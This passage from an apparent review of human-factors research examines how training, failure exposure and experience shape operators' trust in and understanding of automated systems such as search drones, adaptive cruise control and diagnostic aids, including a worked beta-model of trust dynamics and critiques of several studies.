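The equipment failures required more improvisation, such as passing a message through a third teammate. In coordination training, teams had practised one routine exchange but not how to depart from it. Johnson and colleagues point to perturbation training, in which trainers disrupt a team's normal coordination. It has helped all-human teams prepare for unfamiliar conditions, which is another reason to vary the scenarios.

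Calibration training taught people that the pilot sometimes malfunctioned and that they should try again when it did. It did not teach them how the pilot decided, including which messages confused it or what it would do with a height it had misread, so they had no better basis for predicting its next action. Trying again was also poor advice for the hijacking, where the team had to notice that the pilot's course didn't match its messages and alert an outside intelligence channel.

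Two other features of the experiment could explain why calibration training didn't help. First, only the pilot could steer, so a team that distrusted it had no alternative and could do little with better judgement about when to trust it. Second, the training did not cover how the algorithm worked or in what conditions. Johnson and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that operators can use this knowledge, so it would be worth adding in a repeat of the study.

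The trust results are also less favourable to calibration training than they first appear. Teams with this training rated their trust in the pilot about the same after the first and last missions, whereas trust fell in the coordination group. But every team had seen the pilot fail several times by the end, so a steady rating isn't necessarily accurate. The coordination teams came to trust the pilot less and handled its failures better than the control group did. The ratings also came from a single question, which may measure little more than a general impression. The longer questionnaire, which covered the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill, did not show the same effect.

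Trainers could use a hidden human pilot to simulate the machine, so that a crew can rehearse before the real one is ready and practise failures that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. The pilot's script needs to include the machine's decision rules as well as its messages, or trainees will get better at predicting the pilot rather than the machine.

### Swapping roles

Cross-training could teach trainees more directly how a machine decides. In human teams, it means practising each other's jobs to learn what a colleague needs and when. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, adapted the method so that a person and a robot swapped roles. In an experiment with 36 people, they compared it with standard reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards. Cross-training significantly improved measures of team performance. People's trust in the robot and how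 well they thought it performed also differed significantly between the two methods.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from people understanding the robot. The robot was also learning, so the team could have improved because the robot adapted to the person. Such adaptation would help in a factory where one worker keeps the same robot. It would help much less with a machine whose behaviour the organisation has approved and fixed, because only the person can learn.

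The follow-up paper, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), also discusses tracking whether the robot's mental model of the task stabilises, to detect human errors during the work. If the model is still unstable after many rounds, the trainee may be acting inconsistently, and a trainer might want to ask why.

Role swapping with a fixed machine could go only one way, with a trainee playing the drone. That trainee receives only the drone's inputs: a detector reading, a battery reading and a clock. Another trainee plays the operator and sees the camera picture, in which a person is waving from under a tree. The trainee playing the drone has to follow its rules and leave. The exercise costs almost nothing and should make it obvious that the drone can't act on a picture it doesn't use. It would also give trainees the facts they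 need for the perspective-taking that Dubrow and Orvis recommend, although nobody seems to have tested this version.

Another option is to let operators set some of the machine's behaviour, on the theory that people can predict choices they helped to shape. Yurkovich tried this with Marines and a robot, but the trial was inconclusive.

### Edge cases from the first session

Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tested what people learn from encountering a system's limits and published the results in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The 16 drivers they recruited knew little or nothing about adaptive cruise control. Each read a short overview of the system, then made four simulator drives about a week apart.

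Each drive had five scenarios. Three were edge cases that the researchers considered routine, such as slow traffic or a merging lane. For half the drivers, the other two were harmless events, such as passing a row of billboards. The other half met two rare edge cases instead, such as the car ahead straddling the lane line or suddenly changing lanes to pass a stopped truck.

After each drive, the drivers judged whether 54 statements about the system were true or false and said how sure they were of each answer. Each answer scored from −30, for a confident mistake, to 15, for a confident correct answer. Drivers who met rare edge cases averaged 8.1 over the four sessions, compared with 5.8 for those who met only routine ones. Both groups improved with practice, but the routine group took until the fourth session to reach the level the other group had reached after the first.

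This suggests that a short course built around edge cases could save a lot of driving. The four-to-one figure is not reliable, however. The two groups improved at about the same rate, so most of the gap was already there after one drive. The drivers who met rare events may have learned a great deal from a couple of them on that drive, or they may have known more to begin with. There were only eight drivers in that group, and Pradhan and colleagues describe no test before the first drive.

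The drivers who met rare edge cases also met more edge cases in total (20 compared with 12), so either the number of cases or their rarity could explain the result, as Pradhan and colleagues point out. They used expert opinion to classify the cases as routine or rare, and the distinction isn't always obvious. For example, they classified driving through fog as routine but following another vehicle through fog as rare.

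The questionnaire may also have favoured the group that experienced rare edge cases. One statement concerned vehicles with unusual shapes and another oncoming traffic, and only that group had followed a cement truck or met an oncoming vehicle in their lane. Correct answers to those statements still have some value, but participants could have remembered the event without being able to predict what the system would do in a new one.

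The better scores were not clearly reflected in how people drove, either. Pradhan and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how smoothly they handled the car after switching the system off. Drivers who had met rare edge cases switched it off in 16% of routine edge cases, compared with 26% for the other drivers. The researchers say they can't tell whether these drivers judged correctly that the system could cope or whether the rare events had made the routine ones seem harmless.

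They suggest introducing rare and difficult cases later, once novices have a basic mental model. This advice is reasonable because the drivers in their study who encountered rare cases rated the driving as more demanding, and it fits the idea of scaffolding. But they didn't test a different order, and their drivers seem to have learned from rare cases in the first session. A sensible compromise is to include one simple rare case in the first session and keep the confusing ones for later.

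### Learning only the failure that training showed

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested what people learn when training includes one kind of failure. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

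All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students but missed two of the ten for the other half, and the researchers made sure those students found out.

The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled most faults correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

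| | Only warned of failures | Also met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Experiencing two missed faults in training made a large difference that a warning alone had not. The groups were small (18% is two people out of eleven), but the gap between them at the first missed fault after training was wide enough to be convincing. It had almost gone by the second, because the warned group had by then experienced a miss themselves. Operators can learn the same lesson from a real failure, but a spacecraft crew might not survive it.

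Students who had seen the alarm fail learned to doubt the alarm, but they still trusted the aid's diagnoses, and the training didn't help them catch a wrong one. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups.

Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse. Trainees who had seen the aid give false diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did no extra checking while the alarm was silent.

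Operators are fairly sensible to judge each function separately. An unreliable alarm doesn't mean that the machine's diagnoses are bad, and an operator who distrusted the whole machine after one missed fault would lose much of its help. But trainers can't count on operators to apply a lesson about one function to another, so training needs to include failures of each function that operators depend on.

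Another experiment on fault diagnosis suggests that the effect lasts at least a week. Each operator trained with an aid that was reliable, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with an aid that both missed and misdiagnosed faults. Operators who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to accept wrong diagnoses. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses caused far more errors than missed faults did. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test, so a trust questionnaire at the end would not have distinguished the groups.

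Wrong diagnoses may do more damage than missed alarms because they give people a ready answer. An operator who happens to look at the readings after a missed alarm doesn't have to reject an explanation that is already on the screen. About a fifth of Bahner's students who followed the wrong advice had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. More checking would not have helped these students, who needed practice at working out what a set of readings implies and noticing when it doesn't fit the diagnosis.

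The review of complacency and bias concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid when it is silent or wrong. Bahner's results support this conclusion for instructions, since most of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the first missed fault. For training, the conclusion still allows for a substantial reduction. A fall from 80% to 18% is well worth having, although an organisation that needs the figure to be zero will need another safeguard.

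### How many failures to include

None of these experiments compared different numbers of failures, so trainers have little evidence to go on. In Bahner's study, two missed faults were enough to change behaviour later the same day. The warned group improved after one. People probably need to experience each kind of failure once or twice, and covering more kinds is probably a better use of time than repeating the same one.

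For the search drone, a trainer might list four kinds of failure: the detector misses a victim, the detector reports someone who isn't there, the route planner uses an old map, and the battery gauge sticks. Each needs to appear at least twice, once to teach it and once to test whether the trainee catches it, which makes eight failures in all. If one run in five contains a failure, the course takes 40 runs, or ten hours at 15 minutes each. At the rate seen in service, one run in 50, it would take 400 runs, or 100 hours.

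Training at the real failure rate is therefore usually impractical, but trainees who meet a failure in every fifth run may conclude that the drone is much less reliable than it is. Telling them the true rate will help, but they should also experience it, because someone who catches eight failures in ten busy hours may still miss the only one in a quiet afternoon. The course could end with a long, mostly uneventful session that contains one failure or none, without the trainees knowing which.

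The course has gone too far if a trainee catches every failure but also recalls the drone from half of its successful searches.

Trainees may learn only the failures on the list, and making the list longer won't remove that risk. The drone's makers will not have thought of every failure, and a trainee who knows that the detector struggles over trees may not think of tarpaulins. The debrief is probably the best remedy available. If the trainer explains that the detector needs a clear view of the victim's body heat, a trainee can work out that a tarpaulin, a car roof or a thick blanket will cause the same problem. Neither Bahner's study nor Johnson's tested whether such explanations help people predict new failures.

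An organisation can test whether explaining one failure helps trainees predict another by leaving one kind of failure out of the course. All the trainees learn that the machine can miss victims under trees, but only half are told why. Everyone then searches for a victim under a tarpaulin, which the course did not cover. If the explanation makes no difference, the course needs to include more kinds of failure and warn operators that they have not seen them all.

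Operators also need to practise failures again after the course ends, since Beggiato and Krems's drivers tended to forget the ones they never encountered. Experiencing a failure in a simulator probably leaves a stronger memory than reading about it, but a week is too short to test whether that memory lasts when the next real failure may be two years away. Refresher sessions should therefore concentrate on failures that operators haven't encountered in service since they last practised them.

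## How trust changes with experience

Operators' trust in a machine keeps changing after training, over months of ordinary use. An operator of the search drone, for example, would usually trust it a little more each time it found victims. If it missed one, trust would drop at once and recover only after a run of good flights.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, expressed this pattern as a formula. They based it on three earlier findings: a person's trust depends heavily on what it was a moment ago, a failure usually changes it more than a success does, and it stabilizes as the person gets used to the same machine.

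### Counting successes and failures

The model gives each person two counts, *a* for successes and *b* for failures. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to *b*. The predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

trust = a / (a + b).

Formally, trust at any moment follows a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on *a* and *b*. The fraction above is the curve's mean, and the curve narrows as the counts grow.

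Four numbers therefore describe a person: the two starting counts and the two weights. Take an operator who starts with counts of 6 and 4, adds 1 for a success and adds 3 for a failure. (These values are invented.)

| What happens | Success count | Failure count | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Ten successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |
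| Twelve more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

One failure cancels half the trust gained from ten successes, and the operator needs to see twelve more successes for trust to return to 0.80. The number of successes needed is the failure weight divided by the success weight, multiplied by a/b just before the failure. In this example, it is 3 × 16/4 = 12.

The same failure has a different effect if it comes earlier or later:

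| When the failure comes | Trust before | Trust after | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first flight | 0.60 | 0.46 | 5 |
| After 10 successes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 12 |
| After 100 successes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 80 |

A failure on the first flight lowers trust the most, but trust recovers quickly. A failure after 100 good flights barely lowers trust, though full recovery takes much longer. That small drop is reasonable if the drone is unchanged and the failure was bad luck, but it is too small if the failure means that something has gone wrong with the drone. The formula treats both cases the same because it assumes that the machine's ability never changes.

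Even in this model, a success can change trust more than a failure does when trust is already low. An operator with counts of 2 and 18 has trust of only 0.10. One success raises it by 0.04, while one failure lowers it by 0.01.

With enough experience, trust settles at a fixed level. If the machine succeeds with probability *r*, that level is

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight).

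For a drone that succeeds nine times in ten, the trust of the operator in the example ends up at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Trust would match the success rate only if the two weights were equal. But 0.75 isn't necessarily poor calibration, because a trust rating is not an estimate of the success rate, and a missed victim may well matter more than three good searches.

### How well the formula fits people

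Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 short trials in about an hour. The participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while a detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, indicated whether the drones' pictures contained a threat. They rated their trust after every trial.

The researchers' new model predicted each person's ratings from the detector's record and the other 38 people's data, with a typical error of 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had typical errors of 0.10 and 0.14, but they lacked some of the behavioural information they were designed to use. The new model also received each person's first ten ratings and a new one every tenth trial after that. When it received a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

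For most participants, the fitted failure weight was larger than the success weight, as expected. But the formula did not describe everyone well, and Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the pattern, "oscillators" reported trust that rose and fell far more than the detector's record would explain, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout.

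In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found the same three types among 130 people doing a similar task with a less accurate detector, which was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect little of the technology. They were also the least likely to follow the detector without checking the pictures themselves, which was sensible given how often it was wrong.

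Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from seven such characteristics with 70% accuracy. That may be useful for deciding who needs extra attention in training, but it is too weak for choosing operators because it would misjudge three people in ten. The types also describe how people rate a detector in a single session, not how well they work with a machine over a year.

### What one trust score leaves out

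The design of Chung and Yang's experiment shows a more basic problem with trust ratings. At the lowest reliability, participants saw the detector catch 8 threats, miss 2, raise 36 false alarms and give 54 correct all-clears. Its alarms were therefore right 8 times out of 44 (18%), while its all-clears were right 54 times out of 56 (96%).

A participant who had worked this out would believe every all-clear and check every alarm. But the experiment measured trust on a single slider, from no trust in the detector to absolute trust, and no position on it could accurately show that the participant trusted the all-clears but not the alarms.

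The same thing happens when a machine does well in some conditions and badly in others. Suppose the operator from the worked example watches 20 flights. All 16 over open ground succeed, and 2 of the 4 over trees fail. With a single pair of counts, trust comes to 0.71. With a separate pair for each kind of ground, it is 0.85 over open ground and 0.44 over trees. The operator can use only the separate counts to judge when to send people on foot. To keep them, the operator has to know that trees matter, either from a course or from careful observation.

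The model also assumes that people learn immediately whether the machine succeeded. Operators of a real search drone often don't. If the drone misses a victim and nobody finds out, the flight looks like a success. Ten flights with one unnoticed miss raise trust from 0.60 to 0.80, the same as ten successful flights. If the operator had learned of the miss, trust would have risen only to 0.68. Uneventful use therefore raises trust whether or not the machine is reliable, and operators who have stopped checking it are the least likely to discover its failures.

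### Ten days with a faulty cruise control

In Guo and Yang's experiment, participants found out after every trial whether the detector had been right. *Designer Driving*, by Kazi, Stanton and colleagues, gives a better idea of what happens when people return to a machine the next day. It followed 15 students, none of whom had used cruise control before, over ten days in a driving simulator. Each day they drove for five minutes with adaptive cruise control and then rated it on ten aspects of trust.

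The system always worked for one group. For a second group it always failed, and the car suddenly accelerated once it passed 50 mph. For the third group, the system worked on five days and failed on five, in random order.

Trust rose only in the group with the reliable system. It stayed around "moderate" for the first few days, then climbed and levelled off from day 7. In the other two groups, trust stayed close to "moderate" for most of the ten days, even though the car in one of them ran away every time.

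For comparison, if each day counts as one encounter, the invented weights in the worked example give trust levels after ten days of 0.80 for the reliable system, 0.37 for the one that worked half the time and 0.15 for the one that never worked. "Moderate" trust is 0.5 on this scale, and the failure weight would have to be almost zero to keep an operator there through ten failures in a row.

Kazi and colleagues suggest that drivers in the half-reliable group met too few failures to dismiss the system and too many to rely on it. They attribute the ratings from drivers whose system never worked to automation bias. There are also simpler explanations. Failures in a simulator don't hurt anyone, and people who are unsure how to answer a questionnaire often choose the middle of the scale. One of the ten aspects was the driver's confidence in their own rating, so a driver who was certain the system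 was useless would have scored high on that item, though this could have raised the average only slightly.

The study is also very small. The researchers compared the three groups separately on each of the ten days and found a significant difference only on day 7. With ten comparisons, one significant result could be due to chance. The rise in trust within the reliable group is better supported, because trust on days 5 to 10 differed significantly from trust on days 1 to 4.

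### When people know about the failure in advance

A failure can also do much less lasting damage to trust than the formula predicts. In a driving-simulator experiment with 31 people, a car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other traffic while its occupant played Tetris. Midway through, the car malfunctioned for about half of them: it signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a scale from 1 to 7.

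On a scale from 0 to 1, trust fell from 0.78 to 0.68, which is close to the fall in the worked example, but the recovery was very different. After one more successful overtaking manoeuvre, trust was back at 5.74 on the original scale, and by the end of the drive it did not differ significantly from trust in the group that had seen no malfunction.

People who were only counting successes and failures could not have recovered so fast. They may have decided that the fault was over, or that a car which pulls over safely when something goes wrong is a fairly good car. (Part of the dip may come from the questionnaire, which was longer at that point. Ratings also slipped a little in the group without a malfunction.)

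Requests to take the wheel had a different effect. The car issues them when it reaches the limits of its design, not because of a fault. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. It fell again after another request at the end of the drive and had not recovered by the last rating, which came soon afterwards. It is still unclear whether repeated requests reduce trust permanently.

A follow-up study varied what its 47 participants knew beforehand. Half learned that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also went through such a stop in practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

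| | Before the malfunction | Just after | After more normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Explanation and practice stop | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The informed group showed no significant drop in trust. Learning about the weakness also did not significantly lower people's trust before the main drive, although organisations tend to worry that it will. This fits Beggiato and Krems's finding that trust in cruise control fell steadily only among drivers who had heard nothing about the system's failures.

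Each of these two groups had only 11 or 12 people, and the informed group got both an explanation and a rehearsal, so either could have produced the effect. The malfunction was also mild, so we can't assume that a paragraph about sensor glare would keep trust steady after a crash.

Steady trust after an explained fault may or may not be justified. If drivers already expected an occasional stop, they learned nothing new from one more and had no reason to change their trust in the car. If the explanation only made the fault feel acceptable, they may have missed a reason for caution, as Dzindolet's students did when they excused an unreliable aid. Trust ratings would be the same in both cases, but a researcher could distinguish them by sending the car towards another white truck and observing which drivers put the game down.

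### Teams over two sessions

Trust can fall over a longer period when failures continue. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied 22 teams in the same kind of simulated drone mission that Johnson and colleagues later used, again with a researcher posing as a computer pilot. Each team flew ten missions over two long sessions, one or two weeks apart, and faced failures of both the pilot and the equipment. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, on a five-point scale.

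McNeese and colleagues suggest that people brooded on their experiences between sessions and came back with a worse opinion of the pilot. A simpler explanation is the timing of the questionnaire. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the pilot headed for enemy territory while denying it, and the participants rated their trust soon afterwards, with only some other forms in between. The lower score may reflect those ten minutes more than the two weeks. A rating before the final mission would have shown which explanation was right.

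The statistical evidence is also weak, since the overall difference between sessions just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The paper describes the rating scale inconsistently, with 1 meaning strong agreement in one place and strong disagreement in another. Trust across the team also fell, not only trust in the pilot, so fatigue at the end of a seven-hour day may explain some of the decline.

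Teams that performed badly reported less trust in the pilot on one of the questions. McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the low trust or the poor performance came first. Repeatedly missing targets gives a team reason to lose trust in the pilot, but distrust may also lead a team to coordinate badly and miss its targets.

### Soldiers in the field

Trust develops differently in the field than in the laboratory because operators in the field can often leave the machine behind, whereas laboratory participants have to keep working with it.

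West Point's Modern War Institute describes an exercise in which 357 cadets met Spot, a four-legged robot, during summer training. About three in four had never used a robot in military training. Researchers had a couple of minutes to explain what Spot could do, and the cadets could use it or ignore it. The cadets gave it orders in ordinary speech, while a researcher steered it by remote control so that it seemed to respond on its own.

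Most cadets in the platoons that raided a group of buildings did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end. Then they sent it ahead to scout, and it went through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. The platoons that had to push through thick woodland to attack a vehicle started out keen, but the robot was noisy, slower than they were and bad at the terrain. They gave up on it after experiencing these problems a few times.

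This field account has no trust scores over time, and the two missions differed in more than the robot's performance. Still, it shows that people who stop using a machine stop seeing what it can do, which the counting model leaves out. In the worked example, trust recovers after twelve more successes, but the drone can't have those successes if the operator leaves it in its case. Some cadets never gave Spot an order, so they had no experience of it on which to base trust.

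The cadets who abandoned the robot may have been right, since a loud, slow scout is poorly suited to a stealthy approach. But it would be a mistake to apply that judgement to the raid, where the same robot was useful. A trainer could guard against this by having every platoon try the robot on both missions before deciding where to use it.

Longer preparation does not guarantee high trust. The US Army tried out robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, with soldiers commanding them from inside a crewed vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on the 12 soldiers who took part. The soldiers had trained in simulation and then on the vehicles. Three of the four robotic-vehicle crews shot well, scoring at least 600 points out of 700.

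The soldiers still had only low to moderate trust in the robotic vehicle. On a scale from 1 to 7, its operators rated its trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and its gunners at 3.50. Even after what Brewer and colleagues call substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology.

In their debriefs, the soldiers said that the systems were new and had safety and reliability problems, and that it wasn't always clear why one had failed. The vehicles also had to drive slowly in autonomous mode for safety, which gave crews another reason to drive them manually.

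The soldiers' low trust may have been accurate, because the vehicles were unfinished prototypes with known faults. If so, these scores don't show that training failed, and more training would have been the wrong remedy. Brewer and colleagues expect trust to rise as the vehicles improve and soldiers get more practice with them. Their published ratings don't show how trust changed during the exercise, so it is unclear whether it was already rising. The averages are also rough, because there were few soldiers and their answers varied widely.

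### Trust at second hand

The Fort Carson gunners rated the vehicle's self-driving as a problem although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners had picked up the operators' opinion. Relying on an operator's opinion is reasonable if the operator's experience is typical, but one operator's unusually bad experience can make people who have never used a machine distrust it. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi have since proposed a trust model for teams with several people and several robots because, they say, nearly all earlier models cover one person and one robot.

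Reputation matters most for machines that rarely act. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system briefly takes control when it calculates that the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Most pilots will never need it, so they can't build trust by watching it succeed. Lyons, Ho and colleagues tracked pilots' opinions of the system after the US Air Force brought it into service. They found that pilots generally trusted it and that its reputation, including stories of pilots it had saved, strongly influenced that trust.

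For such a system, an honest account of what it has done across the whole fleet is more useful than any one pilot's experience. The account has to include the times the system acted when it shouldn't have or failed to act when it should have, because stories of rescues spread without the organisation's help.

People may also hold on to an opinion after the evidence has changed. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose a model of trust based on hysteresis, the lag with which some materials respond to a force. With hysteresis, an operator's trust would depend on the order in which the system's successes and failures occurred. Order has no effect in Guo and Yang's model, where ten successes and one failure leave trust at 0.70 in any sequence. An experiment could test whether order matters by showing two groups the same successes and failures, with the failures early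 for one group and late for the other, and asking for trust ratings well after the last of them.

### Experience of AI in general

Using many other AI tools does not give an operator experience with this drone. The two kinds of experience are easy to confuse because a recruiter's form is likely to cover only the use of other tools.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people's general experience with AI relates to their use of its advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most background.

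The study compared different people at one point in time, so it doesn't prove that any individual passes through those stages. People who learn a lot about AI may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of giving new operators a short, general introduction to AI. It could leave them with just enough familiarity to over-rely on the machine, and it wouldn't teach them when this particular drone returns home.

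In the counting model, general experience would set an operator's starting counts, and flights with the drone would add to them. An operator with starting counts of 6 and 4 has trust of 0.60, as does one with counts of 60 and 40. After ten successes, the first operator's trust rises to 0.80 and the second's only to 0.64. If the first flight is a failure instead, trust drops to 0.46 for the first operator and 0.58 for the second. The second operator holds firmer opinions from earlier experience and so learns more slowly from the drone, which is a disadvantage if the drone is unlike the machines those opinions came from.

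An organisation could find out which kind of operator it has by asking which tools a person has used before and how far they relied on them, and then asking separately about this machine. The second set of questions would cover how many hours the person has operated it, in which conditions, and which failures they have seen. The conditions matter because an operator with 300 hours on the drone, all over open fields in summer, is still a beginner at flying it over trees.

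## How understanding and awareness change with experience

Experience seems to improve understanding a little for some operators, while attention often slips. Someone with 300 hours on the search drone should understand it better than a beginner and watch it at least as closely, but even an operator with an excellent mental model can miss what the drone is doing now.

Most of the studies that follow people for weeks or months are of drivers using adaptive cruise control or partial automation. Partial automation adds automatic steering within the lane, but drivers must still watch the road.

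### Learning that levels off

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. The drivers read the owner's manual, then drove a test car along the same route ten times within two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance all followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, in which early practice brings large gains and later practice brings smaller and smaller ones. For mistakes, the law would say

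mistakes on drive *n* = mistakes on drive 1 ÷ *n*^*b*,

where *b* sets how fast the person learns. Suppose a driver makes 40 mistakes on the first drive and *b* is 0.5 (both values are invented). The driver then makes 28 on the second drive, 18 on the fifth and 13 on the tenth. Practice up to the fifth drive removes 22 mistakes, and the next five drives remove only 5.

The learning curve never goes completely flat, but everything the study measured had stabilised after the fifth drive, a total of 185 km or 3.5 hours at the wheel. The same amount of driving may not be enough for a familiarisation course, because the route was the same every time and limitations that the drivers never ran into tended to disappear from their mental models, even though all of them had read the manual. A driver's learning could therefore have levelled off while they were still forgetting those limitations. Beggiato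 and Krems's simulator drivers had forgotten in the same way, and Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of the limitations from time to time.

Forgetting a limitation also affects where people look. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* covers the road study and an experiment on what drivers know beforehand. It reports that correctly informed drivers did less of a side task in situations the system couldn't handle, while drivers who had forgotten a limitation were less aware of the situation by the second trial.

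### Six months with a new car

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, covered broader experience than ten drives on one route. It followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and drove it wherever they liked. Six times over about six months, they answered 23 questions about the system, eight on what it does and 15 on its limitations, and rated how confident they were in their true/false answers. Thirty-seven people completed the study.

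| Average score (%) | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68.6 | 73.7 | 74.9 |
| What the system does | 89.5 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| Its limitations | 57.5 | 64.5 | 65.9 |
| Confidence | 70.6 | 79.4 | 84.1 |

Owners already knew at the start what the system does. Their scores on its limitations rose by about one and a quarter questions out of 15, nearly all in the first month, and barely changed over the next five months. Neither this gain nor the overall improvement quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08), so both are uncertain. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the study says that understanding "improved", which overstates the evidence. Owners' confidence, however, clearly rose.

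Carney and colleagues then sorted the drivers into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The week 1 scores below are calculated from the changes they report.

| Group | Drivers | Score at week 1 | Score at week 24 | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 75.3 | 90.5 | +19.2 |
| Strong but unconfident | 8 | 62.5 | 87.5 | +2.8 |
| Weak but confident | 12 | 70.6 | 67.0 | +18.5 |
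| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 62.8 | 51.6 | +8.9 |

The largest group is the most worrying. These twelve drivers, about a third of the sample, ended up getting a third of the questions wrong but were nearly as confident as the best-informed drivers. Their confidence rose almost as much as that of the ten drivers who had learned a great deal. The eight drivers whose scores improved most gained hardly any confidence.

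The grouping can't show that some people learn from experience and others don't, because lucky or unlucky guesses on the last questionnaire can place people in a strong or weak group and make them appear to have improved or declined. The mismatch between knowledge and confidence at week 24 is better supported because it doesn't depend on the earlier scores.

Surveys of people who already use these systems also find large gaps in understanding. Huang, He and colleagues surveyed 287 users in China for *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* and found that only 27 had a relatively strong understanding of both adaptive cruise control and lane centring. They cite a survey by DeGuzman and Donmez in which 47% of owners held mistaken beliefs about adaptive cruise control, such as that it has no difficulty with a stationary vehicle.

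### From the questionnaire to the brake pedal

After the six months, 27 of Carney's owners drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car ahead that had drifted towards the shoulder. Drivers with better questionnaire scores did not brake or steer any sooner.

The researchers had already put two other groups through the same drive. They had used screening and training to make sure that one group understood the system well and the other poorly. The six-month owners' scores fell between the two. Their reactions did too, roughly:

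- When the car ahead drifted, the owners were as quick as the strong group and quicker than the weak one.
- They were slower than the strong group to react to the motorcycle.
- At the work zone they did not differ clearly from either group.

A short, thorough introduction seems to have improved understanding more than half a year of ownership did, although some of the strong group may have known more to begin with because of the screening.

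When all three groups were pooled, higher scores were associated with faster reactions in every situation. Carney and colleagues attribute the lack of an association among the owners alone to the small sample, and they may be right. But the pooled result depends heavily on the contrast between people who had been taught a lot and people who had been taught little, so it doesn't show whether an extra point gained through driving makes anyone quicker to brake. Nobody tested the owners in the simulator at the start, so their reactions may not have changed at all.

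*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared experienced users of adaptive cruise control with non-users. In a simulator, 26 drivers encountered a stationary car in their lane, once with the system on and once driving manually. Both groups had a higher risk of collision with the system on. Among the users, safety margins were strongly related to what drivers believed the system would do, but not to how much they trusted it. The correlation with beliefs was negative, presumably because a high score meant agreeing with a false statement about the system. After the near miss, drivers' mental models became more accurate, but their trust did not change.

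Bianchi Piccinini's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Driver's behavioural adaptation to the use of Advanced Cruise Control (ACC)*, describes what appears to be the same experiment but gives nearly the opposite result. This weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence that a driver's reaction depends on understanding and that trust hardly matters.

| | Thesis, 2014 | Article, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about stationary objects | No relation to safety margins across all 26 drivers | Large correlation with margins among users |
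| Trust | More trusting drivers came closer to the stopped car | No influence |
| Switching the system on | Drivers came closer, but not significantly | Higher collision risk in both groups |

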